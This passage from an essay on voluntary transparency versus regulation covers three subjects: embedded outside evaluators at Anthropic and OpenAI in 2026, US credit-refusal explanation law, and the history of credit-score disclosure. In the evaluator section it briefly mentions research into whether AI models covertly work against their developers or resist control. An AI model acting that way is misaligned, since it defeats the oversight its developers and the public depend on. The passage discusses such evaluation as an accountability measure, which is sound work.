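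The public knows about the difference between the two versions of Anthropic's report only because METR was allowed to read both. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agreed that the risk of catastrophe from Anthropic's July models was low, but thought it plausible that they had already crossed the company's own early-warning threshold. METR calculated a factor of 1.97 from one of the indicators in the private report. An early warning is useful only if someone gives it promptly, but a company has an interest in treating a borderline result as a pass.

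### Outside assessors

Outside testers used to see most models only once the models were finished and about to go on sale. Apollo Research, which studies whether models covertly work against their developers, argues in *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026) that this is too late, because some of the worst risks may arise while a company is using a model internally. Many of these risks also depend on the company's monitoring and procedures as much as on the model. Apollo Research adds that tests of finished models could not have caught the problem behind the break-in at Hugging Face, because that problem arose much earlier in development.

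Testers also had little freedom to publish. OpenAI's *Strengthening our safety ecosystem with external testing* (2025) reproduces parts of the company's contracts with testers, who needed written approval before publishing anything. The contracts treated their own terms and all outputs of unreleased models as confidential.

In September 2026 Dario Amodei of Anthropic proposed that every frontier developer give outside evaluators "ongoing, employee-like access", and committed his own company to doing so. Sam Altman, the head of OpenAI, then pledged the same. The White House pledge later that month also included outside assessments but did not specify this level of access.

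Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) announced in October that METR staff were working inside the company. EconoTimes' *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools* (2026) reports that the six evaluators have company equipment and workspace. Four organisations agreed to narrower pilots at OpenAI in November.

| Assessor | What it examines | What the company can withhold from the public |
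|---|---|---|
| METR, at Anthropic | Risks from Anthropic's models and research, using internal data and interviews | Non-public information, but Anthropic cannot veto a report |
| Apollo Research, at OpenAI | Whether models covertly resist control, and whether OpenAI would notice | Confidential information, and remarks by staff that OpenAI will not confirm and Apollo Research cannot prove independently |
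| METR, at OpenAI | Misbehaviour in OpenAI's largest run of reinforcement learning (training by trial and reward) | Confidential information |
| Transluce, at OpenAI | The quality of OpenAI's own tests for deception and similar behaviour | Non-public information, and all results on models used only inside OpenAI |
| Goodfire, at OpenAI | What happens inside models during training | Confidential information; the findings are mainly for OpenAI's researchers |

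METR's first report from inside Anthropic is an example of what such arrangements can produce. Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) describes how METR's staff held about fifteen interviews over eleven weeks and studied internal data on computing power, staffing and the use of AI. They concluded that Anthropic was probably improving its models at about twice its earlier rate, though they would not have been surprised by 1.3 times or 3 times.

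Readers can do little to check this estimate. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) opens by stating that Anthropic removed most of the evidence METR had found most informative. Anthropic said the cuts were "aimed at removing confidential information that could accelerate other AI developers". That worry is legitimate, but it applies to almost any detailed evidence about how fast a company's research is moving. METR was still free to state its main conclusions and to list the important evidence it could not discuss.

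Companies do not always cut this much. METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)*, on the dangers of AI agents used inside Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI, says that the companies removed nothing important to its conclusions apart from exceptions noted in the text. The subject may explain the difference, since a rival can learn more from the details of a research programme than from an account of how a company supervises its agents.

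OpenAI's pilots give outsiders less access. Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* sets out the terms of one pilot in unusual detail. From early December, Transluce's staff will have six weeks of access to a few models, including their raw written reasoning, and to a selection of OpenAI's internal tests. They can ask for more, but OpenAI decides whether to grant it. Transluce will report what it asked for and what OpenAI refused, and will send an uncut version of its findings to the safety committee of the OpenAI Foundation's board. Transluce says its access is "not comparable" to an employee's.

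That falls short of what Altman promised in September, as NPR's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026) pointed out. OpenAI presented the pilots as fulfilling the White House pledge, which is plausible because that pledge asks for less. *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators* (Mowshowitz, 2026) noted that OpenAI did not mention Altman's promise. OpenAI may still keep that promise, since Transluce expects broader access in early 2027.

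Limited access can also leave an assessor unable to reach a conclusion, and an inconclusive report is not evidence that a model is safe. In *Principles for Embedded Evaluations* (2026), published in September, Apollo Research warned that embedded evaluations "may not amount to much" if evaluators lacked access or resources, or if companies gave their findings little weight. By early December, Apollo was describing how OpenAI had narrowed its pilot. EconoTimes' *Apollo Says OpenAI Limited Access During AI Safety Pilot* (2026) reports that Apollo may be unable to determine whether the models can act against users.

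### Independence and consequences

Amodei compared embedded evaluators to the government supervisors who sit inside some banks. Gyges (2026) rejects the comparison in *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?*, arguing that METR has too few staff and that Anthropic can revoke any authority METR has. METR acknowledges that some of its employees have strong social ties to people at AI companies and that it shares a research centre with some of them. An accountant with comparable ties to a client would probably have to withdraw from the audit.

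Gyges wrote in September, before METR published its finding about the early-warning threshold. A captured evaluator would have been unlikely to publish that finding, so the objection about independence now looks weaker, but the objection about authority is as strong as before. A bank cannot remove its supervisors, whereas Anthropic can end METR's access at any time, and METR knows this when it decides how strongly to challenge the company.

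Money raises a similar problem. METR took no payment from Anthropic for its assessment, apart from free use of the company's models, and Transluce is taking none from OpenAI. But Anthropic is paying the consulting firm Accenture to evaluate it. When Anthropic announced this arrangement, it said that pooled or government funding would be better, as Stanciuc notes in *Anthropic is funding its own independent evaluator* (2026). In *Partnering with Accenture on embedded evaluation* (2026), Anthropic also concedes that there are no standards yet for what embedded evaluators should see or how they should report it.

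Under the test in *From Disclosure to Self-Referential Opacity*, an organisation is accountable only if outsiders can observe its conduct and a competent body can make it justify that conduct and impose consequences. The assessors help with observation. Transluce can also take a dispute to the OpenAI Foundation's safety committee, but this is a limited kind of hearing because the committee belongs to the organisation under review. None of the assessors can impose consequences. By contrast, the US Food and Drug Administration can withdraw a medical device's authorisation, and some frontier AI laws now penalise breaches of a published safety framework.

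### Whether the pledges changed what companies did

Defenders of voluntary commitments can reply that a partly kept pledge may still be better than none. A score of 53 per cent is poor measured against what the companies pledged, but it would be a good result if they would have done only a quarter as much without the pledge.

The scores cannot show whether the pledge changed what companies did, because Wang and colleagues examined only companies that had signed, and only at one date. Some of their results suggest that the pledge made little difference. The companies that signed in July 2023 averaged 69 per cent, compared with 45 per cent for those that signed in September. Both groups had more than 15 months to act, so Wang and colleagues suspect that the first group's business practices already fitted the commitments better. Every company also reported its models' abilities, which it had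 commercial reasons to do anyway.

The change in outside assessment is better evidence for the defenders. In November 2025 an outside tester working with OpenAI needed written permission to publish and could not reveal the terms of its contract. A year later Transluce could publish its terms and promise to list OpenAI's refusals, and OpenAI had agreed not to ask Apollo Research for cuts simply because a finding was unfavourable. Mowshowitz thinks the pilots deserve some credit because nobody was forcing OpenAI to do anything. The law was not forcing it, but OpenAI was under pressure from the Hugging Face break-in, and Altman made his pledge in response to Anthropic's. The pledges probably contributed to the change, but nobody can say how much would have changed without them.

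Even if pledges are a real improvement over nothing, that does not show they can replace regulation. Judging that requires comparing them with a binding rule, under which OpenAI would have had to answer to someone for promising one level of access and granting another. A broken pledge is still useful as a standard. Because Altman had publicly promised "employee level" access, journalists and the assessors themselves could compare what OpenAI delivered with what he had promised.

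## Reasons for refusing credit

Since the mid-1970s, American lenders have had to give refused applicants their reasons, at least on request. Courts can enforce this duty, unlike the pledges of AI companies, and it covered automated scoring about four decades before anyone published a model card. Its history can also be used to test the claim that voluntary transparency is a step towards regulation, by checking whether lenders explained their refusals before the law required it.

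### What refused applicants used to hear

According to a Federal Reserve report, large retail stores and finance companies began using credit scoring in the late 1950s. By the end of the 1970s, most of the largest American banks, finance companies and card issuers had scoring systems. These systems award points for facts about an applicant, such as how long she has held her job, and compare the total with a pass mark. Other lenders relied on their staff's judgement.

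From 1971, the Fair Credit Reporting Act required a lender that refused someone because of a credit report to name the agency that had supplied it. The applicant could then ask what was in her file, but she might never learn which entry had counted against her. In 1976, a Senate committee wanted applicants to be told more. Its report describes people "told only that they do not meet a particular creditor's standards", as quoted in Consumer Compliance Outlook's *Advanced Topics in Adverse Action Notices Under the Equal Credit Opportunity Act*.

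The legal scholar Rohner (1979), in *Equal Credit Opportunity Act*, recounts how Exxon refused credit to a Ms Carroll without giving a reason. When she wrote to ask for one, she got a form letter stating that the credit bureau "could furnish little or no definitive information regarding your established credit". A federal court held in 1977 that this was not a satisfactory explanation. Rohner thought Exxon presumably meant that the bureau had no record of her. If so, the company had a real reason and failed to convey it. Under the rules in force when he wrote, it could have complied by ticking a line marked "no credit file".

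### From regulation to statute

The Equal Credit Opportunity Act of 1974 banned discrimination in lending based on sex or marital status. The Federal Reserve Board wrote the detailed rules, known as Regulation B. The first version, in 1975, already entitled a refused applicant to "the reasons for such action, if the applicant so requests".

Congress put a stricter duty in the Act itself through amendments signed on 23 March 1976, which took effect a year later. Reasons now had to be "specific". A lender could give them in its refusal or tell the applicant that she had 60 days to ask for them, and it then had 30 days to answer her request. According to a White House file on the bill (Ford Library, 1976), lenders would also have to respond to any application within 30 days, and those with few applicants could give their reasons orally. The amendments also extended the ban on discrimination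 to race, religion, national origin, age and several other grounds. California created its own duty to give reasons the same year, in a law described in *Consumer Credit Denials* (Micheli, 2026).

The Senate committee argued that lenders who knew they had to explain their decisions would be less likely to discriminate. It also expected applicants to learn from the reasons where their credit was deficient. If a lender had relied on wrong or incomplete information, the applicant would have "a chance to rectify the mistake". A federal appeals court quoted this passage in *Fischl v. General Motors Acceptance Corp.* (1983), available on Justia.

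One short notice cannot serve all three purposes equally well. An applicant who wants to correct a mistake needs to know which data the lender used. If she wants to qualify next time, she needs to know what would change the decision. To detect discrimination, she needs to know how the lender treated other applicants.

An applicant can learn from a notice which factor led to her refusal, but to prove that the factor works against women she needs figures for many applicants. Mitchell and colleagues wanted model cards to supply figures of that kind. Early lawsuits show the need for such evidence. The court rejected Carroll's claim that Exxon discriminated against unmarried people by asking about dependents, because she had not made even an initial case. Another woman challenged a card company for considering length of employment, then dropped her suit when an analysis of its applications found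 no statistically significant evidence of sex bias.

### What counts as a specific reason

*Adverse Action Notice Compliance Considerations for Creditors That Use AI* (Dankworth, Gesser and colleagues, 2023) explains that a lender cannot satisfy Regulation B by citing its internal standards or by telling the applicant that she failed to reach a qualifying score. The second answer may be true, but it doesn't tell her what lowered her score. The Federal Trade Commission's consumer guide *Credit Scores* gives "your income was low" as an acceptable reason and "you didn't receive enough points on our credit scoring system" as an unacceptable one.

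The Consumer Financial Protection Bureau (CFPB), a federal agency, took over most of the Federal Reserve's role under the Act in 2011. The CFPB's *Comment for 1002.9*, the official commentary on these notices, requires the reasons to accurately describe the factors the lender actually considered or scored. The lender may not leave out a factor that was a principal reason. It does not have to give a set number of reasons, though the commentary advises that more than four are unlikely to help.

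The rules are stricter about accuracy than about clarity. A lender has to disclose "age of automobile" if that was a principal reason, even if the applicant cannot see what her car has to do with repaying a loan. But the lender need not explain how or why a factor counted against her. It may write "length of residence", for example, instead of "too short a period of residence". The Senate committee's first example of a useful reason was an applicant's "short residence in the area", so the regulator required less than the committee had in mind.

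In 1979 a federal court in Georgia held that the reason "type of bank references" was not specific enough. In *Higgins v. J.C. Penney, Inc* (Counsel Stack, 1986), another court found that ruling unhelpful because it contained no analysis. The applicant in the later case complained that the reason "type of credit reference" did not tell her that the problem was her lack of a major bank card or petrol card. With that information she could have applied for one.

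The reasons must also come from the stage at which the applicant failed. If she passes the scoring stage and an employee then refuses her, the lender has to give the employee's reasons. If her score falls in a grey band and an employee makes the decision, the reasons must come from both stages.

A lender that buys a score from another company usually receives reason codes with it. Under the Fair Credit Reporting Act, a lender that refuses someone partly because of such a score must disclose the score and up to four key factors that lowered it, or five if one is the number of recent credit inquiries. Copying these factors into the refusal notice does not satisfy the Equal Credit Opportunity Act. A notice in the Federal Register (2024) describes the two duties as distinct "despite similar underlying principles". If a lender refuses someone with a fairly good score because her income is too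 low for the loan she wants, the reason codes would accurately explain why her score was not higher, but not why she was refused.

### Choosing reasons from a scorecard

Almost every applicant loses points on several factors, so a lender that uses a scorecard needs a method for deciding which of them were the principal reasons for a refusal. The commentary describes two. Both compare the applicant's points on each factor with an average and select the factors on which she falls furthest below it. The first uses the average for applicants whose total score was "at or slightly above" the pass mark, and the second uses the average for all applicants.

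Take a scorecard with four factors and a pass mark of 200. The applicant has 180 points and is refused.

| Factor | Applicant's points | Average near the pass mark | Shortfall, first method | Average of all applicants | Shortfall, second method |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Payment history | 60 | 65 | 5 | 95 | 35 |
| Balances | 40 | 70 | 30 | 72 | 32 |
| Length of history | 50 | 45 | None (5 above) | 60 | 10 |
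| Recent applications | 30 | 25 | None (5 above) | 33 | 3 |
| Total | 180 | 205 | 25 | 260 | 80 |

The first method ranks balances first, and the second ranks payment history first. Her own points are the same in both cases, but the methods compare her with different groups. Applicants in general score much higher on payment history than those who barely pass (95 points against 65), while the two groups score almost the same on balances (72 against 70).

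In this example, both methods produce the same top two reasons, but in a different order. A lender using the second method would be unwise to name only payment history, since a shortfall of 32 points matters almost as much as one of 35. The methods differ more on the remaining factors. With 50 points for length of history, she is ahead of the typical person who barely passed but behind the typical applicant. The second method could therefore list her length of history as a reason for refusal, while the first treats it as a strength.

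Which list would help her more depends on what she wants to know. She was 20 points short. Raising her balances score to the average near the pass mark would give her 210 points, and she would pass. Doing the same for payment history would give her 185, and she would fail again. The first method is therefore a better guide to what separated her from the people the lender only just accepted. However, she would pass if she raised either score to the average of all applicants, and neither method accounts for how hard that would be. She might pay down a balance in a few months, whereas a late payment can stay on an American credit report for seven years.

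The commentary also allows any other method whose results are "substantially similar" to those of either of these two. Since the two can give different results, a third method can differ from one of them and still be acceptable. Lenders may calculate the averages while developing the system or while using it. If a lender starts to attract applicants with better payment histories and updates its averages, an applicant may get a different first reason than she would have got with the same record a year earlier.

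A lawful explanation is therefore true, but it depends on whom the lender chose to compare the applicant with. The lender need not tell her whom it chose, so she has no way of knowing.

### When a model has no separate points

Both methods assume that each factor has its own points. Many machine-learning models do not assign points this way, because the effect of one input depends on the others. Knight (2024) observes that these technologies are difficult to fit into existing law, although they may let lenders offer affordable credit to people with too little credit history for traditional scoring. Consumer Compliance Outlook cites CFPB research finding that 26 million Americans had no record at the three national credit bureaus and another 19 million had too little on record for a widely used scoring model.

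The CFPB at first emphasised the rule's flexibility. In a blog post that Consumer Compliance Outlook describes, it pointed out that lenders need not explain how a factor relates to creditworthiness or choose reasons from a fixed list. Its 2022 guidance put more weight on the limits of that flexibility. Dankworth and colleagues quote its position that a lender cannot excuse itself by saying that its technology is "too complicated or opaque to understand". In September 2023 the CFPB added that lenders may not rely on its sample forms if the forms do not capture the real reasons. For example, a model that examines bank accounts might refuse someone because her balance often falls close to zero before payday, a reason that a standard checklist may not include.

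The two positions are compatible because lenders have some freedom in how they word a reason but must give the real one. The guidance interpreted an existing rule, so lenders' duties to applicants in 2026 do not depend on whether the CFPB still supports the guidance. In August 2026 the official commentary still required the actual reasons and contained no exception for complex models. A less demanding CFPB might bring fewer cases, but applicants can also sue lenders.

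Data scientists often find the reasons using Shapley values, a method from game theory for dividing a joint result among the factors that produced it. They start with a reference applicant, change one factor at a time until the profile matches the refused applicant's, and record how far the score moves at each step. A factor's effect can depend on which others have already changed, so they average each factor's effect over every possible order.

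Suppose the pass mark is again 200, and the refused applicant differs from the reference applicant in only two ways.

| Profile | Score |
|---|---|
| Reference applicant | 210 |
| The same, but with high balances | 206 |
| The same, but with many recent applications | 202 |
| The same, but with both (the refused applicant) | 170 |

High balances lower the score by 4 points if they are counted first and by 32 if they are counted second, an average of 18. Many recent applications lower it by 8 or 36 points, an average of 22. The two averages add up to the whole drop of 40. The notice would list recent applications first and balances second, and both reasons would be accurate. But neither factor alone would have led to a refusal, so she would pass if she fixed either one, and she could not tell this from the notice.

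On an ordinary scorecard the order of the steps makes no difference, and a factor's Shapley value is the applicant's points for it minus the reference group's average. The commentary's two methods use the same subtraction. Taking people near the pass mark as the reference group reproduces the first method, and taking all applicants reproduces the second. Shapley values can also be used with more complicated models, but the lender still has to choose the reference group.

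The lender also has to decide what counts as one factor. Suppose a model has five inputs that measure different aspects of an applicant's debts. Each lowers her score by 8 points, while her payment history lowers it by 20. Payment history comes first if the lender lists inputs separately, but the debts come first, at 40 points, if it groups them together. When a model has hundreds of inputs and the notice has room for about four reasons, such choices can determine whether the notice mentions her debts.

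Some lenders avoid part of the difficulty by using models simple enough to give each factor its own points. Others use a faster approximation of a complex model, and must then check that the approximation has not named a factor the model hardly used. A lender that bought its model needs the supplier's help with this check. Dankworth and colleagues advise lenders to revise their contracts so that they can examine a model before committing to it. The duty to explain refusals to applicants thus gives lenders a reason to demand information that suppliers might otherwise withhold.

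Lenders can also go further than the law requires. In October 2020 the CFPB held an online event at which teams from the financial industry proposed better notices. Some suggested telling applicants how to improve their chances of approval. The applicant in the last example needs this information most, but the commentary does not oblige lenders to give it.

### Whether law or practice came first

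The 1976 amendments allowed lenders to consider age in a properly developed scoring system, so the Federal Reserve Board had to define one. The Board based its definition on a method lenders had already used for years. The Federal Reserve Bank of New York's *Proposed Revision of Regulation B Implementing the 1976 Amendments* (1976) sets out the Board's proposal, which described a system that assigned points to key questions and weighted them according to past experience with applicants. The later text of Regulation B, in the Federal Reserve version, added that lenders must periodically revalidate their systems by accepted statistical methods.

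The rule requiring lenders to give reasons for refusing credit seems to have come before the practice was common. The Board imposed the duty in 1975, and by July 1976 Regulation B already contained a sample statement of reasons, which the Board proposed to keep with little more than a new title. Rohner called the provisions on reasons probably the most hotly contested in both the first regulation and the 1976 amendments. They would hardly have caused so much argument if most lenders had already been giving reasons. Some lenders may have explained refusals voluntarily before 1975, but the Senate committee evidently did not think this was enough.

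Methods for selecting reasons came later still, and practitioners probably had more influence on them. From March 1977 lenders with scorecards had to name specific reasons, so they needed a way to choose them. The legal question was still open when Taylor (1980) considered it for both judgmental and scoring systems in *Meeting the Equal Credit Opportunity Act's Specificity Requirement*. The Board issued an interpretation on the subject in 1982, and in March 1985 it proposed a staff commentary to make compliance easier (Federal Reserve Bank of Dallas, 1985).

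The present commentary describes two methods and accepts others that give similar results. This wording suggests that lenders may already have been using several methods and that the regulator saw no need to choose between them, but the commentary does not attribute either method to a lender or a scoring company. Even if practitioners devised both, they were working out how to comply with an existing legal requirement to give reasons, which is a smaller role than voluntary practice has in the precursor claim.

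The history also counts against the claim that voluntary transparency can substitute for regulation. Lenders could have chosen to explain their scores at any time from the late 1950s. But unravelling depends on pressure from customers, and a lender loses little if someone it has just rejected as a customer is dissatisfied.

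## The release of credit scores to consumers

Lenders' duty to give reasons helped people who were refused a loan, but not people who got one on bad terms. By 2000 American lenders were using credit scores to set interest rates as well as to refuse applicants. A car buyer with a score of 720 could borrow at 7.5 per cent, while one with a score below 680 paid more than 10 per cent. If the buyer with the lower score accepted the more expensive loan, the lender did not have to tell her that her score had raised the rate, and she had no right to know the score. These details come from the September 2000 U.S. House of Representatives hearing *H.R. 2856—Fair Credit Full Disclosure Act* (2000).

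The California company Fair Isaac wrote the formula for FICO, the most widely used credit score. The three national credit bureaus (Equifax, Experian and Trans Union) applied the formula to their files and sold the scores to lenders. Scores became common in mortgage lending after 1995, when Fannie Mae and Freddie Mac, which buy mortgages from lenders, approved their use, according to *Consumer Understanding and Awareness of the Credit Granting Process* (St. John, 2003), a Fair Isaac statement to the Senate.

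In 1996 Congress gave people access to everything in their credit files except their scores. Greg Fisher, who ran a campaigning website, spent the next two years asking the credit bureaus how many credit cards he should hold to get the highest score. Fisher recounts in *Credit score disclosure timeline, 1996-2005* that someone at Equifax told him there was no right number, and the head of Experian told him to mail any further questions. In September 1999 Representative Chris Cannon introduced a bill to give consumers access to their scores, after a constituent asked to see his own. A law was therefore already under discussion when the first company broke with the rest of the industry and released scores to consumers.

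### E-Loan's free scores

On 22 February 2000 the online lender E-Loan began showing people their FICO scores for free, with a guide to what lenders considered good and what might lower a score. Its chief executive, Chris Larsen, told the House hearing that more than 25,000 people viewed their scores in the first four weeks. One of them described the experience in *Credit Scores as Important as Ever but Harder to Get* (Los Angeles Times, 2000). Her mortgage broker's only comment on an earlier score had been "Wow! That's great!", and she found the site far more helpful.

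Fair Isaac's contracts allowed a lender to reveal a score only when explaining a credit decision. E-Loan got its scores from Equifax through an intermediary, Credit InfoNet. American Banker's *Equifax Pulls Plug On E-Loan After Fico Row* reports that Equifax spent a month asking both companies to stop, then cut off Credit InfoNet on 3 April. Credit InfoNet's chairman complained that this also disrupted service to hundreds of customers who had done nothing wrong. E-Loan stopped releasing scores to consumers on 7 April.

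Fair Isaac had one good objection to E-Loan's service. Each time E-Loan fetched a score, the bureau recorded a credit check, which slightly lowered the score, and E-Loan had not warned its users. But the companies could have fixed this technical fault. By 2003 Fair Isaac was telling consumers that requesting their own reports did not affect their scores.

E-Loan wanted to disclose credit scores, but another company controlled them. A law could help a company in that position by removing the obstacle, without requiring anyone to disclose anything. California's Senate Bill 1607, sponsored by state senator Liz Figueroa, would have both required disclosure and outlawed the contract clauses that Fair Isaac had used.

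### What Fair Isaac accepted and what it resisted

On 2 May 2000 Fair Isaac (2000) wrote about the bill to Adam Schiff, then a California state senator and later the sponsor of the MONITOR Act in Congress. The company supported disclosure by lenders when deciding on a genuine mortgage application, but called it "unwise" to make credit bureaus disclose scores that were not tied to a particular decision.

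Fair Isaac's reason was that a score on its own could mislead. Only the lender knew how it had used the score, so only it could tell an applicant whether she would get the loan or how she could qualify later. Fair Isaac wanted any score to come with the reasons for it, the credit report behind it and an explanation of how it affected the decision.

This argument had some merit. Scores change as new information reaches a file, and lenders set different minimum scores. A mortgage broker told the House hearing that for more than 30 per cent of his clients, the scores from different bureaus varied by over 100 points. Someone who knew only her highest score might badly misjudge her chances of getting a loan. The Federal Trade Commission also thought that a score on its own could confuse people, but it concluded that consumers should get scores with explanations, which is roughly what E-Loan had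 offered.

Relying on lenders had its own weakness, because an applicant who first learns her score when she applies has little time to correct a mistake in her file or look for a better offer. Fair Isaac also noted in its letter that most mortgage applicants deal with intermediaries who "have a large stake in closing the deal". These intermediaries may not be the best people to tell a borrower that her score would get her a lower rate elsewhere.

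### From the Senate vote to federal law

California's Senate passed SB 1607 on 25 May 2000, by 32 votes to 1 according to Fisher's chronology, or 31 to 1 according to American Banker's *Calif. Senate Backs Credit Score Bill*. The bill required disclosure to people seeking home loans. It also let consumers buy their scores with their credit reports for an extra $4, the kind of disclosure that Fair Isaac had resisted.

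Two weeks later, on 8 June, Fair Isaac (2000) published a list of all the factors in its scores. Payment history made up 35 per cent of a score, the amount owed 30 per cent and the length of the credit history 15 per cent. New accounts and the mix of loan types accounted for the rest. The company also announced talks with the bureaus about contracts that might prevent lenders from showing borrowers their scores.

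American Banker's *Fair, Isaac to Tell Consumers Their Credit Scores* reported that people would be able to get their scores from the company's website the following month, but this did not happen. At the House hearing on 21 September, Larsen said that consumers still had nowhere to get their scores. The service that Fair Isaac had ready by late October only explained a score that a lender or broker had already given the consumer.

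Fair Isaac loosened its standard contract that summer. According to American Banker's *E-Loan Offers Free Credit Scores as Sub for Fair, Isaac*, lenders could now disclose a score during any "genuine application for credit". E-Loan still could not reopen its service, because it wanted to show scores to people who had not applied for credit.

The governor signed SB 1607 on 29 September 2000. The following January, Fair Isaac and Equifax announced a joint service, and on 19 March 2001 they began selling scores to consumers. The Los Angeles Times' *For a Fee, Consumers Will Be Able to View Credit Scores Online* gives the price as $12.95, with $8.50 for the credit report and $4.45 for the score and its explanation. E-Loan responded that spring by giving away an imitation score from another company.

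California's law took effect on 1 July 2001. President Bush signed a federal version, part of the Fair and Accurate Credit Transactions Act, on 4 December 2003.

### The paid service and the statutes compared

The table compares the service that Fair Isaac and Equifax sold with the duties in the two statutes. The federal rules are in the U.S. Code's *Disclosures to consumers*, and Consumers Union's *New Law Will Help Consumers Better Understand How Their Credit Score Affects* (2001) summarises the California law.

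| | Fair Isaac and Equifax, from March 2001 | Credit bureaus, by law | Home lenders, by law |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who gets the score | Anyone who pays | Anyone who asks | Applicants for loans secured on a home |
| Which score | The FICO score based on Equifax's file | The current score, or the latest one calculated for a credit purpose; federal law also accepts a score meant to help consumers understand their credit | The bureau score used; under federal law, a lender that used another kind of score can give a bureau's instead |
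| Price | $12.95, including the report | A small fee in California; a "fair and reasonable" fee under federal law | Free in California; federal law provides for no fee |
| Explanation | The credit report, four pages of analysis and advice on improving the score | The range of possible scores, up to four factors that lowered this one, its date and its source | The same facts and a standard notice about scores |

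The paid service explained more than either statute required. Fair Isaac had argued that lenders should disclose scores because only lenders could explain them. Congress required home lenders to disclose scores, but the federal act states that they need not explain the information they pass on.

The statutes did more for home buyers than the sale of scores did. A mortgage applicant in California received the score her lender had used, without paying or asking for it. Someone who bought her Equifax score might learn that her lender had relied on a different bureau. FICO scores based on Trans Union's files did not go on sale to consumers until 2002, and those based on Experian's files did not until June 2003.

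The federal act also voided any contract clause that stops a lender or bureau from disclosing a credit score. This provision is not limited to loan applicants, so it would apparently protect a service like E-Loan's. Fair Isaac's changes to its contracts had not gone that far.

The act introduced a separate notice, covering all types of consumer credit, for people who were offered worse terms because of their credit reports. The notice had to name the bureau and offer a free copy of the report, but it did not have to include the score. BankersOnline's *FACTA and Credit Scores* points out that consumers could not sue a lender for failing to send the notice.

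Neither statute requires companies to disclose everything they had released voluntarily. The score disclosure rules do not require anyone to publish the general weights, such as the 35 per cent for payment history. The federal act also does not require a bureau to sell consumers the FICO score specifically. FI Showroom's *Experian Ends FICO Score Sales to Consumers* (2009) reported that Experian stopped selling it to them in February 2009 but kept selling its own score.

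### Whether the disclosure forestalled a law

Fair Isaac's disclosures did not prevent California's law. The state Senate had approved the bill almost unanimously before the company published its factors, and the governor had signed it before scores went on sale. In Lyon and Maxwell's model, an industry would need to offer much more than a list of factors without anyone's actual score to stop a law so likely to pass.

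The effect on federal law is harder to judge. At the House hearing, Cheri St. John of Fair Isaac said the recent initiatives of her company and others would meet consumers' need for more information. Representative Sue Kelly, who had heard that the bureaus planned to put scores on credit reports, hoped that consumers could get the information "without the need for a new law". She was repeating the claim that voluntary disclosure can substitute for regulation. The subcommittee's chairwoman, Marge Roukema, said the published factors were helpful but not enough.

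Congress then took three more years to act, and for most of that time anyone could buy a score for $12.95. The sales may have made a law seem less urgent, but the bills had other problems too. The hearing took place just before an election, with little time left in the session. In November 2001, The Credit Scoring Site (2001) quoted an Associated Press report that trade associations for mortgage bankers and large credit bureaus were sceptical of a new Senate bill.

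### Where the law's wording came from

The federal act seems to have taken its wording from California's law rather than from the service that Fair Isaac sold. Both statutes require bureaus to supply the same five items, in nearly identical words. FindLaw reproduces the California text in force in 2025, so later amendments could explain some of the similarity. However, Senator Charles Schumer told the House hearing in 2000 that he had modelled his own bill largely on California's, which makes borrowing the more likely explanation.

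The statutes match an older industry practice in one detail. They require up to four factors, and Fair Isaac had long supplied lenders with up to four reason codes for each score. But BankersOnline traces that limit to the official interpretation of Regulation B, so the practice had developed alongside a legal duty.

The duty on home lenders also matches what Fair Isaac said it would accept. But the company was commenting on a bill already before the legislature, so its letter is not evidence that it proposed the duty. The letter may have made that part of the bill easier to pass. It did not keep the duty on credit bureaus out of the bill.

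### Why Fair Isaac changed its position

The threat of a law was probably part of the reason. A representative of the National Association of Realtors told the House hearing that the prospect of legislation in California had contributed to the industry's changes. In June 2000 Peter McCorkell, who had signed the letter to Schiff five weeks earlier, told American Banker that the company still had reservations about disclosing scores but thought disclosure "inevitable" and wanted to do it in the best possible way.

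Yet the same events fit a commercial explanation. In March 2000 Fannie Mae announced that it would stop relying on the FICO score because it was "too opaque". In May, Trans Union and Experian said they were developing scores to show consumers. On 7 June, the day before Fair Isaac published its factors, Freddie Mac publicly called on the company to make sure borrowers could get their scores. Fair Isaac risked losing its place in the mortgage market if it disclosed nothing, whatever California did. The theory of unravelling relies on this kind of pressure from large customers.

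Fair Isaac was still resisting disclosure by credit bureaus on 2 May, but by 8 June it had given up hope of preventing it. The Senate vote and the announcements by Trans Union and Experian all came between those dates, so the order of events does not show which pressure mattered more.

Fair Isaac's explanation is that the public had become interested. St. John told the Senate in 2003 that market research five years earlier had found too little demand for an effort to educate consumers about scores. If so, E-Loan had shown that the demand now existed, and within a year Fair Isaac was charging for what E-Loan had given away. Public interest helps explain why Fair Isaac sold scores, but it explains less well why the company released the list of factors for free.

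E-Loan fits the precursor claim better than Fair Isaac does, since it disclosed scores before any law required it and then campaigned for such a law. Others had started that campaign, as Cannon's bill was older than E-Loan's service and Consumers Union had wanted disclosure for years. E-Loan added practical experience, so when the industry argued that people would not understand their scores, Larsen could tell Congress about 25,000 people who had seen theirs and, in his view, had understood them well.

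## Professional principles, platform labels and European explanation rights

E-Loan and Fair Isaac were companies with products to sell, but individual professionals have also written standards of openness through their societies and research groups. Some of these standards closely resemble the explanation requirements in European law, though the legal duty to explain decisions predates them.

### What the professionals asked for

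Diakopoulos, Friedler and colleagues wrote *Principles for Accountable Algorithms and a Social Impact Statement for Algorithms* for a research group called Fairness, Accountability and Transparency in Machine Learning. Eleven of the thirteen authors worked at universities, one at Microsoft and one at Google. The document sets out five principles and asks developers to publish a "social impact statement" when they launch a system. The statement would name the person responsible for harm, describe the training data and compare error rates between groups, much as model cards later did.

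The Association for Computing Machinery (ACM), a large international society of computing professionals, followed with seven principles in its US Public Policy Council's *Statement on Algorithmic Transparency and Accountability* (2017). The table compares both documents with the GDPR, the EU's data protection law.

| Subject | Diakopoulos and colleagues | ACM | GDPR |
|---|---|---|---|
| Explanation | Developers should be able to explain decisions, and the data behind them, in non-technical terms | Institutions "are encouraged" to explain both their procedures and specific decisions | People can demand "meaningful information about the logic involved", in plain language |
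| Challenge | A visible way to seek redress, and a named person to handle it | Regulators should encourage ways to question decisions and obtain redress | A right to put one's case, contest the decision and have a human step in, with some exceptions |
| Decisions covered | Those an algorithm makes or informs | Those an algorithm makes or informs | Those based solely on automated processing, with legal or similarly significant effects |
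| Training data | Disclose the sources and how developers cleaned the data | Keep a description of how the data was collected and examine it for bias | No specific duty to describe it to the public |
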